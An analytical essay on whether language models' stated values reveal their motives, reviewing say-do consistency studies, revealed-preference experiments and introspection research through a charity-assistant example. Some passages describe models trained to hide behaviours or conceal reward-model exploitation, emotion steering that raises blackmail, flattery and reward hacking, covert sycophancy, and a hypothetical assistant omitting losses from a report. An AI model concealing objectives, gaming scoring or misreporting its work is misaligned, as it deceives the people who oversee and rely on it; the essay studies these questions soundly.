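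The trustees could reasonably say that whatever makes the assistant favour candid reports is the effective motive for its candour, even if that motive belongs only to a character. They would still have to worry that the character might change. Models can behave very differently after a small change in the wording of a prompt, and Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability is potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They reply that each conversation may produce a separate agent, or that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind all the different answers. Chalmers takes a view related to the first reply in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, where he argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" with "quasi-desires", which are tied to conversation threads and not to the underlying model.

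If each conversation has its own agent, the statement "I care about honesty" is at most evidence about the agent in that conversation, and the trustees would have to assess the next letter from scratch. If the model always wants to please the user, it would say it cares about honesty to anyone who seemed to want to hear that. The statement would then be no better evidence of its motives than the same statement from a collector who might only want approval.

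Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, also finds a single goal. He adopts an interpretationist view because it is generous to models, and accepts that they have a great many beliefs. For example, he asked ChatGPT several questions about Balzac, including which town an admirer should visit to see where he married. He thinks we could have predicted its answers only by supposing that it believed Balzac married in Berdychiv. But he says we should attribute to a system the desires it ought to have given its needs, and a language model has no needs. To explain its answers, we need only suppose that it wants to play the "chat game", in which a player responds to text as a cooperative speaker would. On this view, a model that writes "I care about honesty" is making a move in the game, and is neither describing itself nor lying.

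Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that models can't plausibly have the intentions that would give their sentences meaning. If so, models make no avowals. Their output could still be evidence, as a rash is evidence of measles, but we would have no reason to give it the presumption of truth that we give a person's statement about what she wants.

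The single desire Frankish attributes to a language model, to play the chat game, explains less when the model has real choices to make. Suppose the assistant could tell supporters about some spoiled grain or leave it out, and either report would be a cooperative response to the request. If one model nearly always mentions the grain and another nearly always omits it, their shared desire to play the chat game can't explain the difference.

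### Motives without a settled character

Aristotle distinguished people who do the right thing against their inclinations from people whose feelings and reason agree. The two may act identically but have different characters. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) applies this distinction to language models. Zare describes a not-yet-peer-reviewed study in which researchers found representations of emotion concepts inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Altering these representations changed how often the model used blackmail, flattered users, or exploited flaws in how a task was scored. Although such states affect what the model does, Zare doesn't think they amount to a character.

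According to Zare, that requires a system to have something at stake, a continuing history and an integrated model of itself. A flat battery limits what a robot can do whether or not anyone mentions it, but a later sentence can contradict a statement that the battery is low. For a system to have a continuing history, past events must change how it evaluates things even when it isn't given a log of them. The model of itself ties this history to lasting values, which may come from other people, as ours do, but must be harder to replace than a prompt.

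Zare accepts that the necessity of these conditions is "argued rather than demonstrated". Even if character requires them, someone can act from a motive without having a stable character. A man who has never been generous before can give once out of pity. The studies of electric shocks and hotels suggest that people's conduct also depends heavily on their circumstances, but we don't conclude that people have no motives. So if a model lacks a stable character, it could still have an effective motive on one occasion, but we would have less reason to expect the same motive on another.

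A lack of character is a bigger obstacle to having endorsed motives. In the donor's case, shame at falling short would be a sign of an endorsed motive. Zare thinks that shame requires a self with a past and a future standing to lose, and that a model can write convincingly about its shame without having any continuing state of this kind. An apology from the charity's model is therefore weak evidence that it endorses honesty. A change in the model's behaviour in later tasks, without a reminder, would be stronger evidence.

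Zare also proposes a test for stable dispositions. Researchers would disturb a model's internal states for some time, stop, and see whether the model recovers in situations that don't repeat the original prompt. They would compare it with another system that behaves the same way under evaluation but for a different reason, such as an instruction in its prompt. If both recover equally well, the test hasn't distinguished a disposition from compliance. Recovery wouldn't show that the disposition was good, since a bad one can be just as stable.

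### Hume's argument applied to a model

Hume argued that calm passions can motivate a person strongly while causing little emotional disturbance. If he is right, a language model's even tone doesn't show that it has no motives, or that it doesn't care about honesty.

But this only removes an objection, and gives no reason to think the model has the motive. Hume could also explain why the student's desire to pass her test was calm, since what she wanted was distant. Training might work like custom, because it repeatedly rewards the same responses. But Hume thought that custom calms a passion that once caused agitation, and we don't know that the model ever felt anything.

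Hume might not have extended his argument to models. If Qu and Garrett are right, he thought that people feel their calm passions, though only gently, so a model that felt nothing would have no passions. Someone could still apply his argument to such a model by adopting Stroud's dispositional account of desire, but would then face Qu's charge of triviality.

Hume also says that we know calm passions mainly by their effects. What a model says is one of these effects, but Hume doesn't give statements special weight as evidence. If we treat the assistant as he treated the historians of Caesar's death, we should ask why it would profess honesty. An obvious answer is that it was trained to, which doesn't require it to care about honesty. We should be equally cautious if it says it has no desires and only follows instructions, since on Hume's account the student was wrong to deny wanting to revise.

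A more ambitious argument starts from Hume's view that moral judgments are themselves sentiments, often so gentle that we mistake them for thoughts. If these sentiments motivate whoever has them, then anyone who sincerely holds that honesty is right has some motive to be honest. Let *A* stand for a model's statement that honesty is right, *S* for its sincerely holding that view, and *M* for its having some motive to be honest. If *S* guarantees *M*, then:

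P(M | A) ≥ P(S | A)

So once the model has made the statement, it is at least as likely to have the motive as to be sincere, but it may not be very likely to be sincere. We can't tell from the statement alone, so we have to judge the model's sincerity mainly by what else it does. If it is honest when dishonesty would serve it better, that is evidence of sincerity, but it was already evidence of the motive. The argument therefore adds little to what we could infer directly from the model's conduct.

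### Reports of feelings

The student's report that her stomach turned over was useful because she had the feeling and was describing it from experience. We can't assume either if the assistant writes that it feels uneasy about misleading a supporter. It may have no feelings, and if it does, they may not have produced the sentence.

People often write about unease, guilt and pride, so a language model that has learned to continue their writing will produce similar reports whether or not it feels anything. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model with feelings would say it was uneasy 60% of the time, and a model without them would say so 55% of the time. A report of unease would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, which would raise a 10% probability that the model has feelings to about 11%. If its developers had trained it to deny having feelings, its denials could be just as uninformative.

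Zare raises a similar doubt about the emotion concepts that researchers find inside models. Human writing connects fear with anger and shame in regular ways, and a network could learn these connections without having emotions. It can also represent fear because a character in a story is afraid. Zare mentions experiments in which some models could report on their own internal representations, though unreliably and in restricted conditions. This is some evidence that models can access their representations, but a model could access a representation of unease without feeling uneasy.

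Octopuses can't describe their feelings, but in 2022 the UK Parliament passed a law recognising them as sentient. Shanahan describes the report behind this decision, which set out eight neurological and behavioural criteria and found with high confidence that octopuses satisfy seven. The same kind of behaviour is weaker evidence of feeling in a language model because the model, unlike an octopus, may have learned it by reading about human pain.

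If a desire is a feeling, a model's behaviour may not reveal what it desires. We can't avoid this problem by trusting what the model says instead, because we don't yet have good reason to think that its words reveal its feelings.

### Stating a value and making a choice

The donor's friends could easily tell her talk from her other conduct. Frankish says that people's words belong to a vast web of non-linguistic behaviour, and that if we considered only their words, we might do just as well to interpret the speakers as playing the chat game. Nearly all of a language model's conduct is text. It produces text when it writes "I would never hide bad news" and also when it sends an email or enters a payment, and these acts differ in what happens as a result.

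For models, a workable contrast is between stating a value and making a choice. A model states a value when it says what it cares about, approves of or would do. It makes a choice when it has at least two options and the task turns out differently depending on which it takes. Suppose the assistant states a value by telling a supporter that charities should admit their failures. A trustee then asks it to write the annual report from a spreadsheet which shows that a third of the grain spoiled before it arrived. The assistant now has to choose whether to mention the loss in a report that supporters will read.

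If someone asks the assistant what it would do with such a spreadsheet, its answer is still only a statement, however detailed the question. A refusal can be both a statement and behaviour, because "I won't write a misleading report" expresses a value and also leaves the trustee without a report. Consequences within a simulation also count. In the simulated town of Smallville, an invitation can affect who comes to the party.

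A choice isn't automatically better evidence than a statement. The model may have learned both from human writing, and if it has just professed honesty, the most natural continuation may be to act honestly. It also matters what the model takes its situation to be. Zare uses a formula for this, which in simplified form is:

a = π(x, ĉ)

Here *a* is the action, *x* is the agent's internal state, *ĉ* is the agent's estimate of the context, and *π* is the policy that turns these into an action. Two agents with the same dispositions can act differently because one has misread the situation. If the assistant leaves out the spoiled grain because it took the figures for a forecast, the omission is not evidence of dishonesty. If it mentions the grain because it suspects a test, its behaviour is like the donor's when she counts her tin in front of the other volunteers.

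A researcher can ask one copy of a model for its views on honesty and give another copy the spreadsheet without mentioning honesty. The second copy then can't be acting honestly just to stay consistent with something it said earlier. But if each conversation has its own agent, the two copies may be different agents, like the person who answered LaPiere's letter and the clerk who had served his friends. The researcher could avoid this problem by asking for the statement and the choice in one conversation, but the statement might then influence the choice.

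## Tests of language models' stated values against their choices

Researchers have compared language models' stated values with their choices in many thousands of cases. In most of these, the model reads about someone in an awkward position and picks one of two options, and its answer has no consequences. Most of the published gaps between what models say and what they do are therefore differences between two kinds of statement. The main exception is a study from August 2026 in which models had to do the tasks they picked.

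In an early comparison, *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), Nunes, Almeida and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 two tests that psychologists use on people. One measures how much considerations such as fairness and loyalty matter to someone's view of right and wrong in general, and the other measures how wrong they think particular acts are. Each model answered fairly consistently within each test, but the values it endorsed in general didn't match its verdicts on particular acts. Nunes and colleagues called this hypocrisy, which seems too strong, because both tests measured only the models' judgements. Someone who says that loyalty matters little and then condemns a disloyal friend is inconsistent, but she hasn't cheated anyone, unlike some of Batson's coin-flippers.

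### Imagined deeds

A general question and a specific one are easier to compare if their answers correspond. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another*, assembled 1,225 pairs of questions with this property. One general question asks whether children should learn to compete or to co-operate. Its partner tells the model that it is a counsellor at a summer camp, and asks whether it will organise a competitive obstacle course or a team challenge. GPT-4 wrote the specific questions, and two graduate students checked them and rewrote about 15%. The score is simple:

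consistency = matching pairs ÷ all pairs

Random guessing would score 0.50. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest of the 12 models at 0.76, followed by Llama-3-70B-Instruct at 0.73, while Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 0.49. Developers have since replaced all of these models with much more capable ones.

A mismatch in this test may have nothing to do with values. Xu and colleagues included 101 pairs from an economics textbook. In one pair, the general question asks whether GDP counts final or intermediate goods, and the specific question asks how much to count when a company fits $400 of tyres and a $500 CD player to a car that it sells for $20,000. GPT-4 Turbo gave mismatched answers to about a fifth of the economics pairs, and insincerity is an implausible explanation for them. It either stated the rule correctly and misapplied it, or got the specific case right and the rule wrong. The same kinds of error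 may explain some of the mismatches in the moral cases.

Matching answers can also mislead. The 500 pairs about ethics have accepted answers, and GPT-4 Turbo's two answers matched each other in 84% of these pairs. If a model picked the accepted answer 90% of the time in each format, and its mistakes in the two formats were independent, its answers would still match in 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of pairs. The 84% score may therefore mean only that GPT-4 Turbo usually recognised the accepted answer in either format.

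Xu and colleagues also compared raw networks with the versions that developers had trained as assistants. Llama-3-8B's words and deeds matched on 61% of pairs before this training and 64% after it. But when they compared the probabilities the network gave to the two options, rather than its final answers, the similarity fell from 0.97 to 0.82. They conclude that raw networks lack strong beliefs, and that training makes their words and deeds less consistent. The first claim is plausible, because a network that leans 51% toward co-operation in one question and 49% in the other has hardly changed its position, even though its final answers count as a contradiction. The second is more doubtful, because the similarity measure favours indecision and would give a perfect score to a network that gave 50% to every option.

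Xu and colleagues took four models with six or seven billion parameters and trained each to reverse its original answers, either to the general questions alone or to the specific ones alone. If a single motive had produced both sets of answers, changing one set should have changed the other, but the effect was weak and unpredictable. Training the models on paraphrases of the beliefs or on extra situations, or having them reflect on their beliefs before answering, didn't help much. Xu and colleagues infer that what guides a model's words and what guides its deeds don't lie in one unified space.

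People's intentions also affect their behaviour less than one might hope, but they do so fairly regularly. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a small model that learns to give the opposite answer may have learned only that answer, just as a child who has to recite that sharing is good might not become generous. Even so, if developers trained the charity's assistant to profess honesty and did nothing else, this experiment would give the trustees little reason to expect honest reports.

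### How far a principle shifts

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, measured how much a model's favoured principle changes when a question becomes concrete. They wrote 23 general questions about morality, risk, fairness, reciprocity and a few other matters, and 124 specific versions. To reduce the influence of wording, they asked each general question in 11 ways. If *A* is the principle that the model favours in general, the deviation is:

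D = |P(A in specific cases) − P(A in general)|

In the paper's example, a model favours paying people by contribution in 9 of 11 general questions and in 5 of 10 specific cases. Its probability of favouring that principle falls from 0.818 to 0.5, so the difference, D, is about 0.32. Across all the questions, D averaged 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The formula ignores the direction of the change, so these averages also include any cases in which a model followed its stated principle more often than its general answers suggested.

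Gu and colleagues also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities stands in for another. With *p* for the probability of a principle in specific cases and *q* for its probability in general, they add up this quantity for the two principles:

p × log₁₀(p ÷ (q + 0.001))

GPT-4.1 averaged 0.70 on this measure and Gemini 0.42, and the paper concludes that context changes GPT's internal reasoning more deeply. The measure can't show that, because a change of the same size scores higher when a model's initial answers are unanimous. A model that goes from 100% support for a principle to 90% scores 0.16, while one that goes from 50% to 60% scores about 0.008. GPT-4.1 may therefore have scored higher only because its general answers were more unanimous.

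Some of the deviations aren't contradictions. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then said that a driverless car should swerve to spare five people if it would hit one person, but not if it would hit two. Gu and colleagues count the refusal to hit two as a move away from utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most good overall. But the model had only agreed to one death for five. Many people would accept that and hesitate at two, and we would need to know more before concluding that they had abandoned a principle.

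In another case, GPT-4.1 said that people generally care more about looks than money when they choose partners. Answering as a man called Peter, it picked the better-looking woman, but as a woman called Kate, it picked the man with the higher income. This looks like a stereotype about women. The model had stated a belief about people in general and then played two characters, so it didn't fail to act on a stated preference.

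Gu and colleagues had to leave out the third model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions. It was more willing to take a position in specific cases. Their measure would also give no score to a person who declined to say whether one life may be sacrificed for five and then made that decision while driving, so it would not record any gap between her words and her deeds.

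### Two ways to count the same answers

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, ran a much larger comparison. They took 56 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, such as honesty, loyalty and social power, and placed each in 12 countries and 11 areas of life, including work and religion. A model first stated how far it agreed with a value in one of these settings. Separately, it chose between two actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. This gave 7,392 comparisons for each of seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o.

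Shen and colleagues, whose paper won an Outstanding Paper award at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, mainly concluded that models' stated values align poorly with their actions. On their scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.56 and GPT-3.5 Turbo only 0.18. Yet GPT-3.5 Turbo's statement and action matched in 81% of comparisons. Mismatch rates across all seven models ranged from 14% to 19%.

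Both figures are correct. The lower one is an F1 score, which in this case comes to:

F1 = 2b ÷ (2b + m)

Here *b* is the number of times the model rejects a value in both word and action, and *m* is the number of mismatches. The formula leaves out cases where the model accepts the value both times, and models accept most values. GPT-3.5 Turbo had 1,421 mismatches, so a score of 0.18 implies that it rejected a value both times in only about 155 cases. It accepted the value both times in the remaining 5,800 or so.

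The 19% is the better measure of how often GPT-3.5 Turbo contradicts itself, but the F1 score reflects a pattern that the percentage doesn't show. When GPT-3.5 Turbo said that it rejected a value, it still chose the action that expressed the value about nine times in ten. Shen and colleagues estimate that random guessing would score about 0.3, so the model's stated rejections predicted its choices less well than random guessing would. Claude Sonnet 4 more often made the opposite error, endorsing a value and then choosing the action that rejected it in 903 of its 1,106 mismatches.

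These patterns are too lopsided to be just noise, but they may come from the actions the model was offered. In a case about work in India, a model rejected social power and then chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and hold everyone to deadlines. Managers who have no wish to dominate anyone do these things too. A language model had generated the actions, and when people with relevant cultural backgrounds checked a sample of 90, they judged 88% of them correct. If about one action in eight doesn't properly express its value, that could account for a good part of a mismatch rate of 14% to 19%. The choice was also hypothetical, since the model had no real team to manage.

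Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, asked ten models for advice in situations drawn from Reddit, which is closer to how people use chatbots than a choice between two ready-made actions. The values the models stated in questionnaires only weakly matched the values behind their advice. But advice is an imperfect guide to the adviser's own values, because it also depends on who is being advised. A woman who values adventure highly may still tell a nervous friend with two small children to keep her job.

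An action can also conflict with one value because it serves another. Someone who worries about privacy may share her medical records with researchers because she wants to help other patients, and a test that measured only her concern for privacy would record a gap between her values and her actions. *Value-Action Alignment in Large Language Models under Privacy-Prosocial Conflict* (2026) tests whether privacy concerns and prosocial attitudes jointly predict a model's acceptance of data sharing, with privacy concerns lowering it and prosocial attitudes raising it. Models differed considerably in how well they fitted this pattern. The design is better than comparing one value with one act, but it measures acceptance by questionnaire, not by whether a model shares any data. The models also answered all the questionnaires in one session, so their earlier answers could have influenced the later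 ones.

### When a model may decline to choose

Gu and colleagues dropped Claude because it gave neutral answers. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) later focused on such answers in *Mind the Gap*. They tested 24 models to find out how the size of the gap between stated values and choices depends on whether a model is allowed to answer "equal" or "it depends".

They used 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy, care and creativity, which other researchers had drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. To get a model's stated ranking, they asked it which value in each possible pair should take priority when the two conflict, using five wordings of the question. To get a ranking from its choices, they gave it 3,000 imaginary dilemmas in which it played an AI system facing a decision, for instance while monitoring a clinical trial. Another language model had written the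 dilemmas and labelled the values on each side. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the alternative.

Mahajan and colleagues compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between a value's positions in the two rankings and *n* is the number of values, then:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Identical rankings score 1, and a complete reversal scores −1.

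When models had to choose a side both in stating their values and in the dilemmas, the correlations between the two varied widely from model to model. When models could give neutral answers about their values but still had to choose in the dilemmas, the correlations rose markedly, with ρ going from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. But when models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlations dropped to around zero or below for many models.

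An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen without any change in the model. Suppose a model has only three values to rank: honesty, care and privacy. Researchers ask it about each pair ten times, and it gives a neutral answer six times. They then repeat the questions without the neutral options. When the model has no preference between the two values, it picks privacy if that is one of them, and otherwise picks each equally often.

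| Pair | Neutral answers allowed | Model must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty or care | Honesty 3, care 1, neutral 6 | Honesty 6, care 4 |
| Honesty or privacy | Honesty 4, privacy 0, neutral 6 | Honesty 4, privacy 6 |
| Care or privacy | Care 3, privacy 1, neutral 6 | Care 3, privacy 7 |

If the researchers exclude neutral answers, as Mahajan and colleagues did, honesty wins 7 of its 8 remaining comparisons, care wins 4 of 8, and privacy wins 1 of 8. If the model must always choose, its habit of naming privacy moves privacy from last place to first, with 13 wins out of 20, compared with 10 for honesty and 7 for care.

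The researchers also give the model 30 dilemmas. When it has to act, its choices rank honesty first, care second and privacy third. When it may answer "it depends", it does so in 26 of the 30. In the other four, it chooses honesty over care twice, privacy over honesty once, and privacy over care once. Privacy now ranks first because it won both of its comparisons.

| Questions about values | Dilemmas | Stated ranking | Ranking from dilemmas | ρ |
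|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Privacy, honesty, care | Honesty, care, privacy | −0.5 |
| May be neutral | Must choose | Honesty, care, privacy | Honesty, care, privacy | 1 |
| May be neutral | May be neutral | Honesty, care, privacy | Privacy, honesty, care | −0.5 |

With three values, ρ can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so the example exaggerates the jumps. The apparent gap in the top row comes from a verbal habit unrelated to what the model would do, and the one in the bottom row comes from four of the 30 dilemmas.

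In the real study, neutral answers made up between 48% and 100% of a model's answers to the questions about values. Some small Mistral models were also neutral in nearly all the dilemmas, which left too few decisions for a complete ranking. Mahajan and colleagues think that forcing models to choose often creates the appearance of preferences that the models don't have. That seems right, though a neutral answer can also be a trained habit of caution, like Claude's refusal to take sides in the earlier study.

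The best format depends on what one wants to know. If the charity's assistant will have to decide whether to mention the spoiled grain, the trustees should look at its forced choices in similar cases. They will predict these choices better if they ignore the values on which it has no firm view. But a working assistant can often do something else, such as ask a trustee what to do, so a test without that option could make it look more decisive than it would be in practice.

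Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's own ranking into its instructions and telling it to follow that order strictly in the dilemmas. This rarely helped and often made the match worse, including for every Claude model they tested. Liu, Ghate and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, used a similar method with more success, bringing models 14% closer to a target ranking. Mahajan and colleagues report that the improvement in that study was about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. A long ranking of principles may therefore be hard for a model to apply, even when the ranking is its own.

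Liu and colleagues created conflicts between values and compared models' multiple-choice answers with their open-ended replies to a simulated user. In the open-ended replies, the models gave less support to protective values, such as avoiding harm, and more to personal ones, such as the user's autonomy. A model that picks "refuse" from a list may still help when someone asks in conversation, so relying only on its multiple-choice answers could lead people to overestimate its caution.

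### Doing the task one picks

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, argue that studies like Gu's did not test revealed preferences, because a model that reads about a runaway car has no reason to think it is driving one. In their experiments, a model must name its preferred option on the first line of its reply and then carry it out. They tested 20 models from ten companies, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

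In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, with the longer one exactly twice the length. Three of the tasks were tedious: converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically, and writing Roman numerals. The other three were creative: writing crossword clues, metaphors, and joke meanings for acronyms. A model that simply wanted to save effort would choose the shorter version of both kinds. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the two at similar lengths:

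tedium gap = share of shorter choices in tedious tasks − share of shorter choices in creative tasks

A model that chose the shorter list of temperatures 80% of the time and the shorter list of metaphors 50% of the time would have a gap of about 0.3. More capable models tended to have larger gaps. The correlation between capability and gap size was strong for the nine models that always reason before they answer (0.83), and weaker and less certain for the nine that don't (0.58).

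Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion, and argue that developers can't have aimed for it, since many customers want models to do tedious work. But an assistant that cared only about accuracy might show the same pattern. It might prefer to convert 40 temperatures rather than 80 because each conversion is another chance to make a definite mistake. It might still be happy to write more metaphors, since a weak metaphor isn't exactly an error. Researchers could test this by giving the model a calculator and seeing whether the gap shrinks.

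In the next experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. There were 180 real questions from the website Quora, in nine categories, and 20 that Wang and colleagues created in an unusual way. They first let models write whatever they liked, and then had another model compose questions that would prompt similar writing. Wang and colleagues call these "leisure" questions. They turned the choices into Elo scores, a rating system from chess, in which the difference *d* between two scores gives the probability that the higher one wins:

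P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Leisure questions ranked first for nearly every model, often by hundreds of points. Requests to explain concepts and to help with technical problems came next, while requests for ethical judgments and product recommendations ranked low for all 20 models. The typical gap between a model's top and bottom categories was more than 600 points, which means it would choose the top one about 97% of the time. The leisure result calls for some caution because a language model wrote those questions and people wrote the others. The experimenters asked it to write in a casual human style, but the models tested may still have recognised and preferred text like their own.

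A wider analysis of 514 questions covered 15 features, such as how well written a question was and how distressed the person seemed. Models avoided obscene questions most strongly. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, by 310 points on average. With other features equal, a model would choose such a question over one without an unwelcome answer about 14% of the time.

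Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy". They argue that training has taught models to stop flattering people openly, and that the wish to please now shows in the questions they avoid. The models' choices don't establish that motive. A person who avoids telling a friend that his novel is bad may want to be liked, want to spare him, or doubt her own taste. The analysis accounted for the risk that an answer would cause harm, which makes caution a less likely explanation, but a model could still be avoiding hurt feelings. The result also doesn't show that models are dishonest when they can't avoid a question. The charity's assistant might tell a supporter the truth about the grain whenever he asked, and still answer the thank-you letters first if it could choose the order of its work.

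The third experiment offered professional tasks from 44 occupations. Models preferred work in professional, scientific and technical services most and real estate least. Their preferences varied more for jobs than for questions. To save money, the experimenters cut off each response after 300 tokens, or about 200 words, when the work had only begun. The models had no information about this limit, so it couldn't have affected their choices.

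Many models strongly favoured whichever option came first, or whichever came second. In the choices between jobs, Llama 3.3 70B's odds of picking the first option were 257 times its odds of picking the second, other things being equal. The effect was much weaker in models that reason before answering. Wang and colleagues randomised the order and removed the effect from their scores, but an observer would learn almost nothing about the tasks from a single choice by a model like Llama 3.3 70B.

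The same tendency complicates the claim that more capable models have more coherent preferences. Wang and colleagues checked how often each model's preferences formed a circle, like the donor's choices between giving, shoes and a concert. More capable models had fewer circles among the Quora questions. When the researchers excluded the models with the strongest order effects, this trend remained for the Quora questions, though with weaker evidence, but largely disappeared for the jobs.

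Wang and colleagues also let the models choose what to do. They asked for writing on any subject, and another model labelled 336 of the 400 essays "contemplative". Memory and attention were the most common themes. In a separate setting, they told each model it had free time and gave it a terminal, web access and up to ten turns, with the option to stop early. The models differed much more in this setting. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, such as the Mandelbrot set, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Weaker models often got confused by the tools and stopped.

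These sessions come closer than anything else in this literature to showing what a model does when nobody has set it a task. More capable models used more of their available turns and covered more topics. But telling a model to do whatever it likes is still a prompt, and models are trained on many stories about what machines do when left alone. We can't tell from a drawing of the Mandelbrot set whether it reflects an interest in mathematics or an idea of what an AI system would find interesting.

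Wang and colleagues never asked the models to state their preferences separately, so their results don't show how large the gap is between statements and real choices. They mention two other relevant studies from 2026. Yamin and colleagues compared stated with revealed preferences and found only moderate coherence. Zhou and Ackerman tried to get better work out of models by offering outcomes that the models had said they preferred, and found no reliable effect, which is some reason to doubt that the models wanted those outcomes much.

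Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so their behaviour isn't automatically better evidence than what they say. Wang and colleagues reply that it is hard to guess the "right" answer when the choice is between sorting 20 words and sorting 40, and that the model has to do the work either way. The first point is a good one, but the second assumes that it matters to the model which work it does, and the experiment was meant to test that.

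### What a gap can mean

Suppose the charity's assistant says that charities should admit their failures, then leaves the spoiled grain out of the annual report. Before concluding that it was insincere, the trustees should check whether the way they set the task led to the omission. They could change the order of the options, reword the request, and let the assistant ask for guidance. If it then mentions the grain, the test caused most of the mismatch between its stated view and its choice, as in the example of the three values.

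The assistant's values may also be unstable. Suppose that it favours openness 80% of the time, at random, in both its statements and its reports. Its statement and its report will agree in 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of cases, so it will contradict itself about a third of the time even though its underlying lean stays the same. Xu and colleagues found roughly this rate of contradiction for many models. They say they checked that randomness and wording didn't explain their results, but other studies may be more exposed to this problem. The trustees could test for this instability by repeating both requests many times. Such instability should also produce contradictions in both directions about equally often, so it wouldn't explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's tendency to reject a value and then act on it.

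If the assistant's words and actions are each consistent, it may have been answering different questions when it made the statement and when it wrote the report. It could believe that charities should admit failures and also that an annual report isn't the place for details of a single shipment. A more specific question would help, as it did in the survey about the pill. The trustees could ask whether this year's report should say that a third of the grain spoiled. If the assistant says no, its omission fits its views, whether or not the trustees approve.

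If the assistant says yes and still leaves out the grain every time, its words and conduct really do conflict. It may still be sincere, since people like the unwilling addict mean what they say and fail to do it. The assistant would be insincere only if something in it favoured hiding the loss and it professed openness anyway because of the impression this makes. The trustees would have better reason to suspect this if it told supporters that the report should include the loss but told a manager who wanted good publicity that it shouldn't. The published tests weren't designed to detect this kind of difference between audiences, so a high rate of mismatches in one of them is poor evidence that a model is insincere.

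## What language models' own explanations of their conduct show

If the charity's assistant leaves the spoiled grain out of the annual report, the trustees could ask it why, and its answer would probably sound reasonable. To judge how accurate such answers are, researchers need to know the true explanation from another source. Some have trained a tendency into a model and then asked the model about it. Others have added something to a prompt that changes the model's answer, or altered the model's internal state, and checked whether it reports the change.

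### Tendencies that researchers trained in

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models into tendencies that nobody had described to them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports, for example, that those that had learned to take risks described themselves as risk-seeking. This self-description is better evidence of a model's motives than an assistant's claim to care about honesty, because developers reward assistants for professing honesty, but nobody had rewarded these models for saying that they liked risk.

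The result doesn't show that the models observed anything about themselves. Training that makes a model favour bold options might also make it favour bold words, including when it describes itself. An observer could still treat the model's statement as evidence of the tendency, because the statement would still depend on it.

A model might also describe itself correctly by guessing what anyone would prefer. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that even quite small models reported their own preferences better than chance without special training, probably because common sense guided both their choices and their reports. The researchers therefore invented characters with random preferences, which nobody could guess, and trained a model with 32 billion parameters to choose as those characters would, but never to describe their preferences. Late in training, its choices improved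 only slightly, to a score of 0.92, while the faithfulness of its reports rose sharply to 0.83. Two saved copies of one model can therefore behave almost identically even though only one describes its preferences well, so an observer couldn't tell them apart by their conduct alone.

A model's self-descriptions can also change as its behaviour changes. Some narrow kinds of training make a model harmful in general, and *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that such models described themselves as more harmful. Their descriptions shifted back after further training made them safer. The effect was clear in models trained on trivia questions. Models trained on computer code showed a weaker effect and often produced irrelevant output. The models may have described themselves as harmful only because they had come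 to say alarming things on many subjects, but the descriptions were accurate.

### Hidden behaviours and a hidden objective

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing the regulation of AI or favouring a particular country. Some models learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and others from invented documents that described it. Many readily disclosed the behaviour when asked directly.

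To create harder cases, the researchers had another model rewrite the confessions to reveal nothing, then trained the 56 models on the rewritten versions. This made confessions much rarer, but all the models still showed their hidden behaviour more strongly than the model they were built from.

This makes a denial very weak evidence. If the assistant says it has no hidden aims, the trustees would need to know how its developers trained it to answer that question. A confession is better evidence, but its source matters. The models that had learned from documents confessed more readily, and they may have been recalling what they had read about themselves.

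In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit biases in reward models, the networks that developers use to score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then had investigators look for this single hidden objective. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues questioned a public replica of the model that had learned 52 behaviours that exploit such biases, and its answers disclosed only two of them.

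Shenoy and colleagues then attached an "introspection adapter", a small set of extra parameters, to the replica. They had trained the adapter on hundreds of other models with known behaviours, so that each model would describe its own behaviour with the adapter attached. With the adapter, the replica described 16 of the 52 behaviours across 100 general questions, including one it had picked up without direct training. But none of its answers stated that it was trying to get a high score from the reward model.

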